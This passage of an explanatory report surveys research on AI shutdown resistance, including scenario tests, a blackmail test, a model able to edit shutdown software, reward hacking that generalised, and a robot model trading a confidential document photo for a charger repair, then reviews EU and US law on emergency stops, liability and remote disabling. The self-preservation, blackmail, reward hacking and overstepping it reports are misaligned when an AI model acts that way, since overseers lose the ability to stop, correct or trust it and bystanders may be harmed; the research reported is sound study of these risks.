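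The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some scenarios involved avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI in training | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
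| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made a clear difference, so such text seems to affect behaviour. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data and removed discussion of AI in general, not just fiction, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from stories like *2001*.

The 45% and 51% are also hard to interpret, because a model that picked at random between two actions would choose the misaligned one half the time. The ordinary model's score may therefore reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave. The 9% is easier to interpret, because random choice would be very unlikely to produce it over thousands of scenarios.

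After post-training, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. Even the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, though they also found that some ways of adding such text did lasting damage.

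Adding good examples seems more promising than removing frightening stories. It had a larger effect, and the models lost at most four percentage points on average in tests of general ability. However, the study measured choices in written scenarios and did not test whether the models would resist a real shutdown.

### Dinner menus and other explanations

A model can start giving replies that resist shutdown after training on examples that have nothing to do with hostile machines. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find small sets of training examples that look harmless but change a model's behaviour. One set contains 150 exchanges on subjects such as a dinner menu for six and a week in Japan. They trained a small model on this set and then asked it about topics such as its own deletion. Six of its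 80 replies showed at least a faint sign of resistance. In one exchange, the user said a failing startup would delete everything, including the model, and the model replied with a question about whether it could do anything to prevent the deletion.

In a follow-up, the researchers retested datasets aimed at 18 different behaviours and found that 71% of the datasets increased shutdown-resisting replies, whichever behaviour they targeted. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in their first collection, and they suspect that the extra training may have made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown. The original model often answered such questions with disclaimers or standard refusals. If so, the training did not make the model more determined to avoid shutdown.

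The search tried an enormous number of datasets to find these, so an ordinary collection of recipes probably wouldn't have the same effect. The model was also tiny, with 1.7 billion parameters, and could only reply in text. Still, the results weaken any argument that resistance in a model's replies must come from science fiction. They also give developers a reason to test for such resistance after every round of training. When 21 machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and guessed their side effects, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

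Bad behaviour can also spread from one task to others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task properly, also misbehaved elsewhere. Standard safety training fixed their behaviour in chats but not in agent tasks. Training documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character removed the wider misbehaviour. This overlaps with the explanation based on stories, because the models appear to have learned from text what kind of character cheats.

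Misalignment doesn't always spread this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code consistently became misaligned on unrelated questions. The models learned the coding task before the wider misalignment appeared, so stopping training earlier could prevent it.

The simplest rival explanation, from the coffee argument, is that shutdown prevents a system from finishing its task. One model in the blackmail test gave this reason in its output, where it wrote that it had to act because decommissioning would end its ability to serve its assigned goal. A film character could have said the same thing, so we can't tell from the output whether the model was working out a plan, imitating a plot, or both.

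Text about AI probably contributes to this behaviour, but nobody has measured how much fiction alone contributes. To test this directly, researchers could train two models on the same text, except that one model's text would omit stories about hostile machines but keep news and research about AI. They could then compare how the models respond to an actual stop command while working as agents.

### A robot with a low battery

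Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) connected several LLMs to a small wheeled robot in *Butter-Bench*, a test by the company Andon Labs. The robot was built on the same kind of base as a robot vacuum, and its main job was to deliver butter in an office. To put a model under pressure, they let the battery run low and made the model believe that the charger was broken. They then offered to fix the charger if the model sent them a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop.

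Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, but Sharrock and colleagues warn that the model may not have understood that the document was confidential. Its message described the screen as an email inbox. The incident resembles a plot in which a machine betrays someone to stay alive, but to show that the low battery caused it, they would need to find that the same model refused the request when its battery was full.

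The robot's more physical failures involved stairs. The model tried to drive down them before the researchers told it that it was controlling a wheeled robot. Another time, it moved closer to some stairs to take a photo that would warn people about them, misjudged the movement and drove off the edge. The best model completed 40% of the delivery tasks, compared with 95% for people steering the same robot. A heavier robot that made the same mistake on a staircase could injure someone below. A sensor that stopped the wheels at the edge would help regardless of what the model had read.

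## Who must provide an off switch, and who pays when it fails

European law requires an emergency stop on most machines but not on household appliances. The United States has no general rule requiring one on either. If a stop control is missing or doesn't work and someone gets hurt, liability law decides who pays, and the EU has extended its liability law to software.

### Machines and appliances in EU law

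The main European rule on stop controls is in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive whose rule on emergency stops is very similar. The Regulation defines machinery broadly, as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. Both a humanoid robot and a fan heater fit this definition. But the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's separate rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. Those rules require a heater to be safe, but not to have an emergency stop.

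The exclusion doesn't apply to electrically operated furniture, so the motorised base of an Eight Sleep bed is probably machinery. The hub that heats the bed's water is more likely an appliance.

Home robots are harder to classify. 1X's humanoid NEO is meant for homes and does chores, so 1X could argue that it is an appliance like a dishwasher. It also has a wireless connection, so the radio rules cover it and the exclusion could apply. But a walking machine with arms poses the dangers the Machinery Regulation addresses. The Regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a cautious maker would follow the stricter rules until the Commission or a court settles the question.

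Two other EU laws apply to both kinds of product. The first, the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since December 2024. It requires consumer products to be safe and covers risks that more specific laws leave out. Makers must consider how a product affects other products, how secure it is against attackers and whether it can learn. A maker that discovers a danger must correct it immediately, warn customers and notify the authorities. The Regulation doesn't specifically mention off switches, but a maker would find it hard to argue that a robot nobody can stop is safe.

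The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of its other duties start in December 2027, including secure default settings and security updates, which must generally continue for at least five years. The Act requires stricter checks for some products, including home assistants and smart door locks. It should help against ordinary hacking but may help less against prompt injection, which no single update fixes.

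### What the emergency-stop rule requires

The Machinery Regulation makes the usual emergency stop requirements legally binding, including latching and a separate start command. The control must also be easy to identify, see and reach. A stop command inside a phone app would probably not meet this requirement.

The Regulation exempts only two kinds of machine from having an emergency stop. The first is portable machines that people hold or guide by hand. The second is machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk, because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures that the danger calls for. The maker of a walking robot might claim the second exception by arguing that cutting the power only makes the robot fall. This argument is weak, because the Regulation also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements. For example, the button could make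 the robot kneel before its motors lose power, which would also help meet the requirement that the stop create no additional risks.

The rules on lost power and lost connections may be harder to meet. Neither failure may lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, a stop command must still take effect, and no moving part or object the machine is holding may fall. Read literally, these rules prohibit a humanoid that collapses or drops a hot pan when its battery fails, and they would also prohibit the thrashing seen in Beijing if a lost remote connection caused it. However, a company may demonstrate a noncompliant machine at a European trade fair if a sign makes clear that it doesn't comply and people are adequately protected.

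The Regulation sets goals but doesn't specify how fast a robot must stop or how gently it must come down. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but those for home humanoids are not ready.

### The AI Act's stop button

The stopping rule in the EU's AI Act covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and it must halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement is useful because switching a system off may not always be the safest option.

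The Article doesn't explicitly require the button to work independently of the AI. In Palisade Research's test, a model could edit the shutdown software behind the robot dog's red button. A similar button might appear to comply, but it would hardly allow the effective oversight the Article requires.

The rule also fits homes awkwardly. It refers to a "deployer" who enables people to oversee the system, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The maker must still design the system so that people can oversee it, but a family has no duty to decide who will, and a visiting child who needs to stop a robot has no assigned role.

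None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as biometrics and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A gas boiler launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying. An update that gave its software control over the flame would probably count as a significant change, but smaller updates will be harder to judge.

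### Is a home assistant high-risk?

AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component or itself be a regulated product, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission expects many smart home appliances to fail at least one of these conditions.

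An AI system can be a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. The guidelines give two examples from home heating. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently could qualify if its failure might cause an explosion, a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that only adjusts a heating schedule would not qualify if the worst result of a failure was discomfort or a higher bill.

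An assistant that switches on a portable heater falls between these examples. Its purpose is convenience, but a misunderstood request could start a fire. Under the guidelines, an incorrect output is a malfunction, and a system endangers people if it puts a product into an unsafe state, though the danger has to be more than theoretical. The guidelines also cover remote services, including an assistant that runs on a distant server.

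If the heater has a reliable thermal cut-out, the assistant's mistake is unlikely to start a fire, and the assistant's maker has a good argument that the assistant is not a safety component. That argument is much weaker if the heater has no reliable cut-out. Even then, the assistant would probably not be high-risk, because makers of ordinary Wi-Fi heaters can usually assess their heaters' safety themselves. This result is reasonable for a well-protected heater but harder to defend for a badly designed one. The guidelines are only a draft. The Omnibus later reworded the definition of a safety component but kept the part about dangerous failures, so these examples probably still hold.

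The Omnibus removed machinery, including robots that count as machinery, from the products to which the AI Act's main high-risk duties apply directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, but the ordinary emergency-stop rule applies to machinery whether or not it contains AI.

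### American safety rules

The United States requires stop controls on some home products. Under CPSC rules, the blade of a walk-behind power mower must stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle control. An automatic garage door must reverse if it hits something while closing. No comparable federal rule covers home robots or appliances that an assistant can switch on.

CPSC relies mainly on voluntary standards, such as the UL standard for portable heaters. By law, it can't impose its own rule if a voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it. Voluntary standards work reasonably well for heaters, because large retailers often insist on certification, but less well for a new product such as a humanoid robot, which may have no suitable standard.

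Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours when they have information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. In 2023, a California jury convicted two Gree USA executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. A company that received repeated reports of an assistant starting heaters by mistake could also have to report, even if nobody had been hurt.

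CPSC negotiates most recalls with the company, though it can order one after a formal hearing. It is meant to have five commissioners, but President Trump removed three in May 2025, and by that September only one was left. The agency still announced recalls in 2026, including the Frigidaire and Fisher & Paykel range recalls. A contested recall or a new rule for robots would test its capacity more.

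### Who pays for a heater fire in the EU?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets new rules on compensation. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from 9 December. The previous directive still applies to older products, so it would cover a heater first sold in 2024 even if the heater caused a fire in 2028.

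Suppose a tenant asks her assistant to turn on the bedroom lamp, and it starts a portable heater instead. A duvet touching the heater catches fire. The tenant burns her arm and loses belongings worth €20,000, and the fire does €50,000 of damage to her neighbour's flat. Both the heater and the assistant reached the EU market in 2027, and the heater's maker supplied an add-on that lets the assistant control it.

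The tenant has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect.

She can argue against the heater's maker that a heater sold for remote use should have turned itself off before the duvet caught fire. A court considers foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other connected products. Because the maker supplied the add-on, it could hardly call a mistaken command unforeseeable. If the heater also broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such fires, the court would presume that the heater was defective. Failing a voluntary standard doesn't create this presumption but would still be useful evidence.

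The tenant can also claim against the assistant's maker, because the Directive treats software as a product. One misunderstood request doesn't prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect perfect understanding. However, a court presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction causes damage in ordinary use, and starting a heater when someone asks for a lamp seems to qualify. If she had said "I'm cold", starting the heater would look reasonable, and she would have to argue that the assistant should have asked before switching on something hot.

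Much of the evidence will be in the companies' logs. Once the tenant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If a company withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

Even with complete logs, it may be impossible to tell why a language model selected the heater. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the tenant to prove a defect, but she shows that one is likely, the court must presume it. The same rule applies to proving that the defect caused the fire. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions. A recording in which the tenant clearly says "heater" would greatly weaken her case against the assistant's maker, though the heater might still be defective.

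### Dividing the bill

The tenant may be able to recover full compensation from the heater's maker, even for damage caused by the assistant's mistake. The Directive holds a manufacturer liable for defective parts and services connected to its product with its consent. The assistant could be such a service because the heater has no voice control without it. If the tenant had instead plugged an ordinary heater into another company's smart plug, the heater's maker would be liable only for defects in the heater itself.

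The assistant's maker could reply that the heater was badly designed. A component supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the product maker's instructions. If the heater's maker chose not to require confirmation before a remote start, the assistant's maker could use this defense, but it would still have to explain why its software selected a heater instead of a lamp.

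If both companies are liable, the tenant can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can then seek a share from the other. If the heater's maker is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can claim from a company that stored and shipped the heater. This helps buyers of cheap imported heaters, whose makers may be hard to sue.

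A court may reduce the tenant's compensation if she was partly at fault, for example for leaving the duvet there. A 25% reduction would leave her with €15,000 for her belongings. The neighbour would still be owed the full €50,000, because the Directive doesn't let companies pay less when a third party, here the tenant, contributed to the damage. The neighbour could also sue the tenant under national law, but would usually have to prove that she was careless. The companies might also try to recover a share of the compensation from her.

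The same rule would apply if an attacker had started the heater with a planted calendar invitation. The companies couldn't pay less by blaming the attacker, but the tenant would still have to show that a product was defective, perhaps because its security was poor. The companies also can't use their terms of service to exclude liability to her.

These presumptions give makers a financial reason to comply with safety law. If a home robot counts as machinery and has no emergency stop, a person it crushes can cite the missing stop to have the robot presumed defective. The maker could still try to show that the injury happened too fast for a stop button to have helped.

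### Who pays for the same fire in the United States?

In most US states, the tenant could sue the heater's maker under strict liability, which means she would have to prove that the heater was defective but not that the maker was careless. Many states also require her to show that a safer design was feasible, such as a cut-out that trips earlier or a limit on how long the heater runs after a remote command. Other states ask whether the heater was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Complying with a voluntary standard helps the maker but usually doesn't settle the case.

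The claim against the assistant's maker is less certain because American courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. If a court decides it isn't, the tenant has to prove negligence. She might show that the company knew its assistant confused lamps with heaters but failed to add a confirmation step. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by treating AI systems as products.

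American courts give claimants broad access to a company's documents, so the tenant might get the logs as easily as in Europe. However, she might have to argue her case before a private arbitrator if she accepted terms of service that require it. Courts can infer a defect from the kind of accident that a defect usually causes, which is similar to the European presumption for obvious malfunctions. But American law has no general rule that presumes a defect because a product is too complex to explain.

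The table compares what each claim requires.

| Claim | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant against the heater's maker | A defect that caused the damage, with presumptions to help her | A defect that caused the damage, and in many states a safer design |
| Tenant against the assistant's maker | The same, because software is a product | The same if the court treats the software as a product; otherwise carelessness |
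| Neighbour against the tenant | Usually carelessness, under national law | Carelessness |

In most states, the tenant's own carelessness would reduce her compensation in proportion to her share of the fault. A few states still bar a negligence claim entirely if the claimant was even slightly at fault, and in those states she could lose her whole claim against the assistant's maker because of the duvet.

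Overall, the tenant has a better chance against the assistant's maker in the EU. The gap is smaller for a claim against the heater's maker, because both legal systems have long treated appliances as products and investigators can often examine what is left of one after a fire. No court seems to have decided a case like this, so the European presumptions are untested for home assistants.

### Owners who connect their own AI

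Someone who connects an open-source agent to their heater may have nobody to sue for the agent's mistakes. The European Union's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds the same software into a home hub it sells is liable for the software's defects.

An owner who modifies a heater at home doesn't normally become its manufacturer under the Directive. They become one only if they substantially change it outside the maker's control and then supply it commercially or put it to commercial use. But the owner may still lose part of their own claim if they were careless, and a neighbour can sue them under national law.

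The Directive also covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. An EU consumer whose commercial email agent deleted family photographs could claim for the losses. If a backup restored everything at no cost, the consumer might have little to claim.

### Is dangerous advice a defective product?

When Alexa suggested that a girl touch a penny to the prongs of a plug, no appliance was defective. If she had been hurt, her parents would have had to argue that the advice itself, or the software that selected it, was a defective product.

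The EU's highest court rejected a similar claim in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. The new Directive covers software, but its introduction still says that information is not a product, so an assistant's maker could argue that it supplied only information. The child's parents could answer that the software was defective because it lacked a safety check. The parents' argument seems stronger, because the software selected which text to read to a child.

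American courts have made a similar distinction. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be.

American law also protects online services from many claims over content that others wrote, which may matter here because Alexa found the penny challenge on a website. In 2024, another appeals court refused to apply this protection to TikTok after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge". TikTok's algorithm had recommended the video to her, and the court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. The court said the result might have been different if the girl had searched for the video. Livdahl's daughter asked for a challenge,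 but not for a dangerous one, so her case falls somewhere between a recommendation and a search.

An LLM writes its own answers, which makes it harder for the company to blame a website. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, as far as the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

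### When the maker turns a device off

The maker of a connected product may be able to disable it remotely, which can protect owners who never read a recall notice. In 2016, Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone because the battery could catch fire, and that December it announced an update that would stop the remaining American phones from charging. The mobile network Verizon at first refused to distribute the update, because customers travelling over the holidays might have had no other phone to use in an emergency. Samsung's approach was probably better for most owners because they had had months of warning, but Verizon's objection would be stronger for a heater in winter, when losing heat could also be dangerous.

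EU safety law requires a maker to act when its product is dangerous, but generally lets the maker choose whether to warn owners, send a repair or disable the product. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can approve remote disabling as part of a recall. If a heater might start a fire at any moment, a maker that has already warned owners and can't fix the fault remotely has a good reason to disable it. If the danger arises only when the heater runs for many hours, an update that limits its running time would protect people while still letting them heat their homes.

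Liability law adds pressure to fix faults after sale. A European maker can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect results from its software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product is still within its control. Under the Directive, a maker has control if it can send updates. For example, a maker might learn in 2028 that its firmware can leave a heater on, but not send a correction even though it could. If a fire results, the maker can't escape liability by proving that the heater was safe when it was sold.

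Disabling a device can also make the maker liable. If the maker disables a heater during a cold spell and the pipes burst, the owner could claim for the water damage, but would have to show that the heater was defective and not just useless. The case is clearer for a smoke alarm, because the Directive gives weight to whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, and a disabled alarm has plainly failed. The Directive doesn't cover the cost of the defective product itself, so the owner would have to seek a refund under consumer sales law.

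A maker that disabled a product because the law required it has a defence only if the legal requirement caused the defect. An order to stop a heater from overheating wouldn't necessarily excuse a careless update that also turned off its frost protection. The maker should therefore disable only the dangerous function and test the command on a few devices before sending it to thousands.

Some makers disable products for business reasons. In 2016, Nest, owned by Google's parent company, shut down the service its Revolv home hubs relied on, which made the hubs useless. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether this was unfair to customers. It closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds. A refund is adequate for a hub that switches lamps, but someone who depends on a connected stairlift needs a replacement before the old one stops working.
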